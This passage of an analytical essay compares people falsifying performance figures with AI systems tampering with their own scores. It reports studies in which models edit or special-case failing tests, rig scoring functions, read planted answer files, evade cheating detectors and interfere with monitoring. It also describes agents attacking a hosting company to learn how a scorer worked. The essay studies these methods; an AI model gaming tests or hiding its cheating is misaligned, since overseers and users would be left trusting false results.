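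People also differ in how reluctant they are to lie. If a police chief promotes whoever reports the best figures, he will tend to promote people who find lying easy, and his commanders' average reluctance to lie may fall over time. The die-roll experiments don't capture this effect because they generally study people who weren't selected for good results.

### What scientists admit

Scientists also report data that their employers and readers can rarely check, and their careers depend on the results. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) combined surveys that asked them about research misconduct. About 2 per cent of the scientists admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once. Up to 34 per cent admitted other questionable practices, such as publishing data selectively.

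One would expect the gap between these figures if people avoid clear lies more than doubtful ones. But doubtful choices are also less likely to be punished, and some questionable practices are closer to gaming than to falsification, so aversion to lying may explain only part of the gap.

When the surveys asked about colleagues, 14 per cent of scientists said they knew of someone who had falsified results. A whole department may know about the same person, so the share of scientists who falsified results could be lower. Still, the figure suggests that some people didn't admit to their own falsification, and Fanelli considers the 2 per cent estimate conservative.

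Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues surveyed researchers in the Netherlands for *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (2022). To get more honest answers, they used a method that adds randomness to each response, so that nobody can tell from a single answer what a person did. They estimated that 4.3 per cent of researchers had fabricated data and 4.2 per cent had falsified it in the previous three years. Only about a fifth of the researchers they invited at cooperating institutions completed the survey, and they may not be typical.

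Misconduct was less common among researchers who felt more committed to scientific norms, and among those who thought reviewers were likely to detect it. Reluctance to lie and the expected penalty both seem to deter misconduct, although people who cheat may also play down norms or the risk of detection to justify themselves.

### Small steps and shared responsibility

A person who would refuse to tell a large lie might work up to one through small lies, if each seems only slightly worse than the last. In *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016) report that people in their experiments gradually became more dishonest when lying benefited them. However, Abeler and colleagues found that people who reported repeatedly in die-roll studies claimed less.

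Bribery experiments also cast doubt on the idea that serious dishonesty builds up in small steps. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports four studies in which people were more likely to commit severe corruption when they could do so immediately than after starting with minor forms. This could be because a small lie feels almost as bad as a large one, so a person who is going to lie may as well gain a lot from it. On the present evidence, a principal who watches only for small offences that escalate would miss some serious ones.

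The evidence on shared responsibility is stronger. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined experiments in which nearly 11,000 people could lie to benefit their group. When groups played repeatedly, people lied more if their partners did, and lying increased over the rounds. It also cites experiments in which people lied more together than alone.

In one widely used design, two people each roll a die in private and report their numbers in turn, and they are paid only if the numbers match. The second player can lie to earn money for both and think of the lie as helping his partner, who may have reported honestly and feel no responsibility. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* describes a replication that found a similar but smaller effect.

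Large institutions often divide falsification this way, as Phoenix's supervisors and schedulers and Soviet managers and their buyers did. Everyone could blame someone else, and most could say they were protecting colleagues. Sharing the work can therefore lower the lying cost, even though more people could then report the fraud.

### Honesty findings that failed

Research on honesty has had its own problems with false data. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top before starting instead of at the bottom afterwards. The effect failed to replicate, and Collins, in *A default of disbelief*, quotes the researchers' admission that they may have lost confidence in it. The journal retracted the paper in 2021, after Data Colada presented evidence of fraud in its data. Another well-known finding, which had been part of the evidence for the self-image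 account, was that people cheat less after recalling the Ten Commandments. It failed in a large replication in 2018.

In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš (2024) checked test results from 99 of the articles that Gerlach and colleagues had used. He estimated that only about 38 per cent of the studies with significant results would produce a significant result again if repeated exactly. Many unsuccessful studies had probably never been published.

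This is a serious problem for claims that a particular reminder or form design makes people more honest. It is less of a problem for the finding that people give up most of what they could gain by lying, which comes from the reports of tens of thousands of participants and doesn't depend on one treatment beating another. Principals should therefore expect some honesty from their agents but be sceptical that simple measures like these will increase it.

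### The cases nobody caught

Most of the cases in the table are known because someone caught the people involved. Suppose 1,000 hospitals have unreachable targets and keep their own records, 50 of them falsify the figures, and inspectors catch 10. A researcher who studied only those 10 would find both conditions in every case and might conclude that those conditions almost always lead to fraud, even though 950 of the 1,000 hospitals stayed honest.

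Detection also affects which frauds researchers can study. A scheme is more likely to be discovered if it is large, careless or harmful to someone who can complain. A false figure that benefits superiors, customers and inspectors alike may never appear in court records. Researchers who rely on known cases could therefore underestimate how much collusion protects falsification, even while overestimating how often hard targets cause it.

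The scale of the problem is clearest in science. According to Fanelli, American government investigations had confirmed fraud by about one scientist in 10,000 or one in 100,000, depending on the method of counting. If 2 per cent of scientists have falsified something, 200 to 2,000 have done so for every confirmed case. The US Food and Drug Administration's routine audits, which didn't depend on complaints, found about 2 per cent of clinical investigators guilty of serious misconduct between 1977 and 1990.

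Studies that cover a whole population avoid much of this bias. Jacob and Levitt examined classrooms across Chicago, and the Gujarat experiment repeated readings at plants that nobody had accused. Both included honest agents as well as dishonest ones, so they are better evidence about causes than the court records from Xi'an or the Soviet Union. But researchers probably still prefer to study places where they expect to find something wrong.

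In the 1970s, Campbell asked for studies of institutions that had kept reporting honestly, but such studies are still rare. A useful study would start with organisations that had difficult targets, kept their own records and faced little risk of punishment for falsifying them, then use independent audits to find those that reported truthfully. Researchers could then examine whether these organisations had hired more scrupulous people or had superiors who were willing to hear that a target had been missed.

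## AI systems that tamper with their own scores

Researchers can run an AI system on the same task hundreds of times, change a single instruction and log every file the system opens. A comparable experiment on hospitals is impossible, because nobody can give two hospitals the same patients and different targets. Most of the AI experiments use large language models, which generate text and code, and connect them to software that lets them run commands. The tasks usually involve programming, because a computer can score the results.

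### How a score trains a model

A language model first learns from huge amounts of text. Developers then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a scorer gives each attempt a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

In a game, the reward can be the outcome itself, such as a win. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) explains that for harder tasks, developers often can't observe the outcome directly and have to measure it indirectly. For example, they check whether a program passes a set of tests, because they can't check that it will always work.

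The score can also come from people who rate the model's answers, or from another AI model that grades them. Any of these scorers can reward the wrong thing. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a grading model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. It happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train new models, which spread the habit further. This was an unintended error in the grading model, not cheating by the models trained on its scores.

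Cheating can spread in the same way. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts to repair a faulty program. In 2 attempts it repairs the program, and in 3 it edits the test so that it always passes. All 5 get full marks and the other 95 get nothing. Training makes both methods more likely, and at first it favours editing the test, which succeeded more often. This can happen without any intention to deceive, and a developer who looks only at the average score will see steady progress.

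### Tampering and other reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Measurement tampering is reward hacking that corrupts the measurement, for example by editing the test. Other reward hacking games the score while the measurement stays accurate. In a well-known example, an AI system playing a boat-racing game steered in circles to collect bonus items, which the game counted correctly, and never finished the race.

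"Special-casing", where a program might, for example, recognise the exact test inputs and return memorised answers, is harder to classify. The test is intact, but the score does not show how the program handles other inputs, just as the Texarkana pupils' scores showed little about their knowledge of the rest of the subject. Most studies count special-casing, edited tests and copied solutions together, so their rates of "cheating" or "hacking" are higher than the rate of tampering alone.

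### From invented examples to real ones

Roger and colleagues wanted to know whether a developer could detect tampering when every measurement looked good. They created four sets of examples. In one, each example is a short piece of code in which a robber tries to take a diamond from a vault and a protector tries to stop him. Three measurements then check whether something in the vault shines like a diamond, whether something is as hard as a diamond, and whether the vault's printed contents include the word "Diamond".

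In one tampered example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock. The protector has rewritten the vault's code so that it always reports a diamond's shine and prints the word. All three checks pass even though the diamond is gone.

The detectors learned from 5,000 simple examples with correct measurements and 20,000 harder ones, a tenth of which were unlabeled fakes that passed every check. Roger and colleagues tested how often a detector rated a real diamond above a fake one. Their methods beat simple alternatives on most of the four datasets but left room for improvement. The researchers constructed the discrepancies themselves, so the work tested detection and gave no evidence that models tamper.

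In 2024 Carson Denison and others trained models on simple tasks that were easy to game. Some of these models later altered their own reward function in more complex tasks, according to *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported increasingly sophisticated cheating by leading models such as OpenAI's o3. In one case, the model replaced the function that the scoring program used to read the time. If a score depends on speed, this can make a slow program look fast.

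METR also tried telling a model not to cheat. According to Rogero, the model hacked the reward in 80 per cent of attempts, both with the original instructions and when METR added a request not to cheat. The rate was 70 per cent when the request named reward hacking, and 95 per cent when METR asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. The differences between these rates may be partly due to chance, but none of the requests came close to stopping the behaviour.

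### Tasks with no honest solution

When a model passes an ordinary test, someone has to read its work to find out whether it cheated. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by creating tasks that an honest model would always fail. They took programming problems from two established benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. For example, if the specification implied that the answer for an input was 2, the altered test might require 3. In a second version, called "conflicting", they kept the original test and added another that required a different answer for the same input.

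The model could read and edit the tests, but its instructions were to put the specification first, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if it found a faulty one. An honest model would score zero, so every pass counted as cheating.

On large software projects, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks with a single altered answer and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. On short, self-contained problems, it passed only 2.9 per cent of those with a single altered answer. On the conflicting tasks in large projects, Anthropic's Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks. One was to create an object that counted as equal to any text the test compared it with. Another was to count how often the test had called the program and return a different answer the second time.

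The table shows how three changes in the conditions affected cheating on the conflicting tasks.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | Large projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Large projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
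| Option to stop and ask for human help | Large projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help | Large projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions, with feedback | Large projects | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

The loosest instructions told the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible because one test was faulty. A model that special-cased that test was arguably following contradictory instructions as well as it could, so a rate of around 90 per cent under these instructions is weak evidence of dishonesty.

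GPT-5's 54 per cent cheating rate under the strict instructions is harder to excuse, but the test setup partly explains it. The model was instructed to stop, yet the software kept returning failed submissions and prompting it for another attempt. Once GPT-5 could end the task by requesting human help, its cheating rate fell by more than four fifths. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

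Access to the tests mattered even more. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the models almost never passed an impossible task, but they also did worse on the ordinary versions, because programmers use tests to find their mistakes. Read-only access restored performance on the ordinary versions and blocked edits to the tests, but it did not prevent special-casing.

### Files left within reach

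*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested newer models on tasks that could be solved honestly. Each of the 89 programming and system administration tasks had an added folder called "admin" containing the solution and the tests, as if someone had left them there by accident. Software recorded any access to these files. Five models attempted every task under five sets of instructions, for a total of 2,225 runs. The table shows the share of completed runs in which each model accessed the planted files.

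| Model | No warning | General warning not to hack | Warning about a leak | Told to avoid solution and test files | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

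More specific instructions sharply reduced how often four of the five models accessed the files. Gemini 3.1 Pro accessed them more often with a general warning than with no warning. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because a developer who doesn't know about a leak can't tell the model to avoid it.

Even explicit rules were open to interpretation. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the rule against reading the folder's contents might still allow it to run the programs inside.

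The first column probably overstates dishonesty. Roth and colleagues describe a notice in the folder as a sign that models should not explore it, but the text they reproduce only explains what the files are for. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, told the user so in its final report and offered to start again without it, but the test still counted this as a hack. Copying a leaked solution also differs from tampering because it leaves the scorer intact. However, the software recorded only access to the planted files, so it would have missed any other cheating.

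### Harder tasks and longer programs

Models hacked more on harder *Terminal Bench* tasks, but Roth and colleagues measured difficulty by how long models took to solve a task honestly. A longer task gives a model more time to come across the folder, which could explain part of the increase.

Games allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can make a game harder without changing the shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzles, each at five levels of difficulty. Wordle, a word game, became harder with fewer guesses, and the Tower of Hanoi with more disks. Each puzzle had a hidden solution and a bug that the model could exploit. For most models and puzzles, the rate of hacking rose steadily with difficulty. Each combination had only 10 runs, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single rate.

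Zhong and colleagues found the opposite in *ImpossibleBench*, where models cheated more on the impossible versions of tasks that had originally been easy. The two results are compatible. In the puzzles, only the honest solution became harder. In *ImpossibleBench*, every task was impossible to pass honestly, but cheating took more work on complicated programs because the model still had to understand the code well enough to make the false test pass.

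*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on 20 tasks and found attempts at cheating on 18 of them. More models tended to try cheating on tasks near the limit of their ability. The paper used the spread of the models' scores as a sign of difficulty, which is a crude measure because the scores have no spread when every attempt at a very hard task fails.

Long programs may cause a different problem. In *SpecBench* (2026), coding models can see tests that check each feature of a program separately, but not tests that check whether the features work together. The leading models passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap between the two pass rates grew by 28 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the amount of code.

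*SpecBench* treats this gap as reward hacking, but some of it could be incompetence. A programmer acting in good faith can build parts that work separately but not together. The smaller models had larger gaps, as one would expect if lack of skill were part of the cause.

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) uses a design closer to an independent audit. Each task has one scorer that the model can read and, in some conditions, edit. A separate evaluator recomputes the result on an isolated system, using data the model can't access. If the model raises the first score by editing the scorer, the second score won't rise.

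### What models learn from successful cheating

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests may also misbehave in other ways. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the kind of training it uses for its commercial models. According to Rogero's summary, learning to hack rewards drastically increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human ratings removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

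This finding is serious because a model can learn sabotage without being rewarded for it. Anthropic's researchers reduced the wider effects by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a method known as inoculation prompting. A model that then exploits a test is following its instructions, so the reward doesn't also reinforce disobedience. Rogero notes that it is poorly understood why the method works, and that later research found gaps in the protection.

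A model may have learned to do what people want, or to satisfy whatever produces its score. The two usually lead to the same behaviour, so good results don't show which one it has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so a system rewarded for collecting it may learn only to run to the right.

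Researchers trained o3 to hold certain beliefs about what the grader preferred and what users and developers preferred, then tested it on cases where these preferences conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed. The result comes from artificial beliefs in a single model, but it suggests that training on a score can teach a model to pay attention to the scorer.

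Cheating is difficult to remove while the score still rewards it, and penalising its visible signs during training can lead a model to hide the cheating instead of stopping. Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that its pre-release tests had given it no warning of severe misbehaviour, and it has since added a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution.

### When cheating hides what a model can do

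Cheating also makes it difficult to measure a model's ability. METR gives models more than 100 software tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR normally counts any attempt that breaks the rules as a failure, even though the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. This rule is sensible if cheating is rare, but if a model cheats often, how METR counts those attempts can determine the result.

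In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating attempts as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The second figure is far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Excluding the attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, but this left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, and the margin of error ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

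METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust, so it used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This was reasonable, but OpenAI supplied some of those scores, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

Developers also report cheating in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges instances of cheating on tasks in its card for GPT-5.6. *Reward Hacking*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's hacking rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5 per cent, which fell to 20 per cent when the model was told not to hack. These were the lowest rates among the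 models Anthropic compared. The notes also describe two cases of measurement tampering in the strict sense, in which the model altered a scoring system so that it always returned a perfect score.

Figures in system cards can contain honest errors too. Anthropic (2025) published its card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and corrected the results of an impossible-task test in it that September.

The most serious incident so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. About 700 AI agents took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' written reasoning and found that the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's scorer worked, so they could trick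 it or tamper with it (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### What counts as cheating

In these studies, even a single model's rate of cheating varies widely between tests. Roth and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on two other benchmarks, *ImpossibleBench* and *EvilGenie*. All four cheated on 78 to 100 per cent of the *ImpossibleBench* tasks but on no more than 2 per cent of the *EvilGenie* tasks. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most when it could open the planted files and least on *ImpossibleBench*, so a model's rank on one test is a poor guide to its rank on another. Findings are also mixed on whether more capable models cheat more.

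Part of the disagreement is about what counts as cheating. *Coding or Cheating?* flagged one pattern in every model but, on review, reclassified it as ordinary engineering. In June 2026 the software company Cursor had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark. The reviewer judged that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known answer instead of working one out. Retrieval spoils a test of programming ability, though in an ordinary job an employer might be glad that the programmer had looked for an existing solution.

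AI reviewers also miss some cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, where a model could pass only by cheating, they caught 86 to 89 per cent of cases on the short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent in the large projects. One model said its false solution was needed for compatibility with older software, and the reviewer accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

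Many of these tasks are contrived, since few employers write tests that contradict their own instructions or leave the answers in a folder next to the task. But models also misbehave in ordinary use. Researchers at Transluce examined records of real programming sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring or review. According to Rogero, they found high rates of both and judged nearly 2 per cent of the sessions severe. A false claim to a user isn't the same as altering a score, so the findings don't establish how often models tamper outside tests, but they make it less likely that the cheating comes only from strange tasks.

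A low rate of cheating in a test is also inconclusive, because a model that can recognise a test, as Volkswagen's software did, might cheat only elsewhere. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its evaluation environment. METR took some reassurance from how openly Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI would have noticed something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR expects to worry that they have learned to avoid detection. Checking this would require extensive access to the developer's internal systems, which outside testers don't normally get before a model's release.

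## What the human cases allow us to infer about AI

A developer would like to know in advance when a new model will tamper with its score. Hospitals, schools and factories have a much longer history of falsified numbers than AI laboratories do, so it is tempting to apply their lessons directly. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People falsify an indicator when that is the cheaper way to reach a rewarded number.
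2. Training selects AI systems for reaching rewarded numbers.
3. The conditions that made falsification cheap for people will also arise for AI systems.
4. AI systems will therefore tamper with measurements under those conditions.

The evidence from Chicago, New York and Gujarat supports the claim that more people falsify when doing so takes less effort or carries less risk relative to honest work. This claim concerns how often people falsify, not what any one person will do. Most of Chicago's teachers, for example, seem to have stayed honest despite running almost no risk of punishment. We could still claim that people falsify whenever it is to their advantage if we counted a teacher's reluctance to lie as a disadvantage, but then nothing could refute the claim, because we could explain anyone's honesty the same way. The conclusion about AI must be similarly limited, since the human cases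 can suggest which changes will make tampering more common, but not whether a particular model will do it.

Most of the conditions already exist in AI training and testing. A program that must pass every test faces a threshold target. AI agents that write code can often read the tests and sometimes edit them. Developers benefit from high scores, as Soviet ministries did from fulfilled plans. Target tension is also common, and *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) created it deliberately by giving nine AI agents difficult assignments, such as proving an open conjecture in mathematics. It also left clues to where an answer was stored. Average cheating rates ranged from 11 to 78 per cent.

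However, AI systems are easier to measure independently than people are. A developer can run a hidden test thousands of times at little expense, whereas Chicago had to send trained staff into 117 classrooms.

The most doubtful part of the argument is the idea that a system selected for high scores will act like a person who wants them.

### What training on a score produces

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) studied an agent that chooses its actions to maximise the reward it observes. They say such an agent has an "instrumental goal" to cause something if it can cause it and doing so would increase its observed reward.

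In their example, an agent moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants only diamonds, but the program that scores the agent mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user's square would correct this mistake. Two other squares are switches that change the reward for each rock or diamond between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises its reward will set both switches to +1 and collect rocks as well as diamonds.

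In a second version, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens, so the reward program counts diamonds that aren't there. The officials in Xi'an did much the same when they put cotton in the air samplers. Flipping the switches is more like rewriting a police department's rules for counting burglaries.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper in either way. They say "may" because their method, which uses diagrams of cause and effect, can prove that an incentive is absent but not that it is present. They also assume that the agent maximises its observed reward.

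Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training doesn't usually produce an agent of that kind. In his account, reward strengthens whatever led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's ability to recognise rubbish, pick it up and drop it in the bin. The robot may later learn what the button does, but its training has given it no particular reason to want the button pressed. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making that their main aim in life.

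Turner limited his argument to a common family of training methods that directly make high-scoring actions more likely, and wrote that he hadn't analysed systems that begin as language models. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, mentions an objection from the writer Gwern, who holds that many reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target.

Turner's argument seems weaker for language models than for his robot. Language models have usually been trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so when a model earns its first high score, it may already be reasoning about what the grader will check. Training would then strengthen that reasoning along with the useful work. The earlier experiment in which OpenAI's o3 increasingly favoured its grader fits this explanation, though it involved only one model and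 relied on artificial beliefs.

On both Turner's and Everitt's accounts, a model can learn to tamper if it gets a high score for doing so during training. The accounts differ over a system that gets its first chance to tamper after training. Everitt's agent would tamper as soon as it understood that it could, while Turner's might ignore the chance. People are more like Everitt's agent in this respect, because a factory manager who has never sent a false report can still work out that one would earn him a bonus.

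### Translating the squad model

The quantities in the squad model all have rough counterparts in AI.

| Quantity | For the police squad | For an AI system | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | Work needed to solve more burglaries | Computing time and failed attempts needed for a better honest result | Computing time is no burden to a model unless its training penalises it |
| k | Trouble of arranging more false confessions | Difficulty of finding and using flaws in the scorer | One flaw may be enough for full marks |
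| p | Chance of discovery | Chance that a monitor or hidden test detects tampering | The model may learn to avoid detection |
| φ | Suspension or dismissal | A lower reward during training | After training, a penalty may have no effect |
| T | Target for the clearance rate | Pass mark | Usually a good match |
| Lying cost | Reluctance to lie | A trained tendency to refuse to cheat or to report the problem | It can depend heavily on the task and the wording |

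The expected penalty, pφ, has the closest counterpart. In *HACKTRACE* (2026), researchers trained coding models on the reward

R − λψ

where R is the ordinary reward, ψ (psi) is a detector's score for how likely the model is to have cheated, and λ (lambda) is the weight of the penalty. On tasks with conflicting tests, models trained with the paper's own detector stopped cheating when the weight was 1. When it was 0.5, their cheating rate was still about 95 per cent, although this figure comes from an earlier stage of training.

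The squad model would predict a difference like this. If passing earns 1 and the detector gives a 100% probability that the AI model cheated, cheating still earns 0.5 with a weight of 0.5, but nothing with a weight of 1. However, the chance of detection wasn't fixed, because AI models learned to evade a simpler detector based on the words in their code.

### Abler agents and higher targets

Greater capability may not reduce tampering. A more capable model can do more of the work honestly, which would lower c in the squad model. But k would probably fall too, because finding a flaw in a scoring program takes many of the same skills as writing a good program.

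The earlier squad had c = 2, k = 1 and pφ = 4. Suppose that a more able agent has c = 1 and k = 0.25 and faces the same expected penalty. As before, the amount of falsification that makes it cheapest to reach a threshold target is

f = (cT − pφ)/(c + k)

For a target of 10, this gives (10 − 4)/1.25 = 4.8. For a target of 20, it gives (20 − 4)/1.25 = 12.8.

| Agent | Target T | Real improvement e | Falsification f | False share of result |
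|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less able | 10 | 4.67 | 5.33 | 53% |
| More able | 10 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 48% |
| More able | 20 | 7.2 | 12.8 | 64% |

At the old target of 10, greater ability reduces falsification only slightly. If the agent had improved only at honest work, with k still at 1, it would falsify just 3 points. Because it has also become better at falsifying, it falsifies 4.8. If the target rises above about 10.7, the more able agent falsifies more than the less able one did at 10. If k fell below 0.125, it would falsify more than the less able agent even at the old target.

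So in this model, greater ability reduces tampering only if targets don't rise with it and the agent hasn't become much better at tampering. Developers tend to raise targets, because they can't use a benchmark that every system passes to identify the best one. At a target of 20, a developer would have a better system than before but a much less reliable score.

The example is only illustrative, since nobody has measured c or k for a real model and different numbers would give different results. The example also assumes that each extra point of tampering takes more effort than the last. That assumption fails if a single flaw gives full marks, in which case an agent will either do all the work honestly or tamper with the whole score.

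Phan and colleagues also found that, on matched tasks, earlier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were less likely to cheat once they had found an opportunity. In the example, a lower k could explain why newer models find more opportunities, but not why they use more of the ones they find. The newer models' training may have rewarded cheating more often, or may have done less to discourage it.

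### Reluctance to lie

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and machines respond to dishonest instructions. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent that would report die rolls on their behalf, with more money for higher numbers. Another 975 people acted as agents and could earn a bonus by doing what the writer intended. GPT-4 received the same instructions.

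The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* found that people and GPT-4 both nearly always followed honest instructions. But when told to cheat as much as possible, 42 per cent of people complied, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-4. In a second experiment, they reported earnings for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. Only 26 per cent of people followed instructions to hide all the earnings, compared with 61 per cent for GPT-4. Three other language models also usually complied.

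Köbis and colleagues attribute the difference to moral costs, which people bear when they cheat and machines do not. If they are right, AI systems lack the main thing that kept most people honest in the earlier cases, and we should expect AI systems to tamper more than people would under the same conditions.

The experiments are only indirect evidence for this, because carrying out a dishonest order is different from deciding to cheat. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so GPT-4's behaviour could reflect obedience more than indifference to lying. The models were also much less capable than today's. An explicit ban on false reports, added at the end of the user's instructions, reduced cheating more than any other safeguard Köbis and colleagues tried.

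Delegation affected the people giving the orders too. About 95 per cent reported honestly when they did the task themselves, but only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy when they could set a machine's goal on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A developer who asks a system for the highest possible score is in a similar position, since he never has to tell it to cheat.

Some newer models do behave as if they were averse to lying. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 per cent of its.

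A model's own statements are a poor guide to this. GPT-5.6 Sol had rejected the dishonest option in all 200 written dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it. In one of Phan and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 5 had seven protein designs rejected and then found a colleague's submission. It wrote that it shouldn't look at the file, but opened it with its next command.

### Fear of punishment

Ozer and Nti also told some of the agents that a human auditor would review every change they made to a file. In the planned analysis, the fall in cheating was too small to rule out chance, but the effect varied widely between models. The cheating rate fell from 97 to 75 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 95 to 43 per cent for Kimi K3, which the researchers added later. DeepSeek and Qwen models cheated about as often with the warning as without it, although their reasoning mentioned detection much more often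 when they were warned.

A model that doesn't fear punishment should be harder to deter from tampering than a person, but it would also lack the fear that drove many people to falsify, including Chinese officials during the Great Leap Forward and teachers in Atlanta. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, a threat to shut the model down made no clear difference to cheating. Telling a model that it had failed repeatedly and been criticised for it raised the cheating rate from 68 to 86 per cent among the three models that cheated in the planned study. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that other kinds of pressure can increase cheating.

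### Copies, speed and logs

In a large human conspiracy, there is always a risk that someone will talk, though the Soviet files are weak evidence about what size of group is least likely to be exposed. Copies of one AI model have had the same training, so if one would keep quiet about tampering, the others may too, and if one would report it, the others probably would as well.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used 17 experiments with more than 20,000 AI agents to study how cheating spreads. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test and could see their teammates' submissions. In one experiment, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of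 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

Warnings from other agents worked better. In another experiment, a single cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after a second. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. These experiments did not test whether an agent would report a teammate to a human, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

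Using many copies of one AI model makes the result more extreme but not necessarily worse on average. If 5 per cent of 1,000 schools inflated their marks, 50 would have false results. If one AI model marked the exams in all 1,000 schools, either none or nearly all of the results might be false. In that case, an investigator who found false results in one school would know to check the others.

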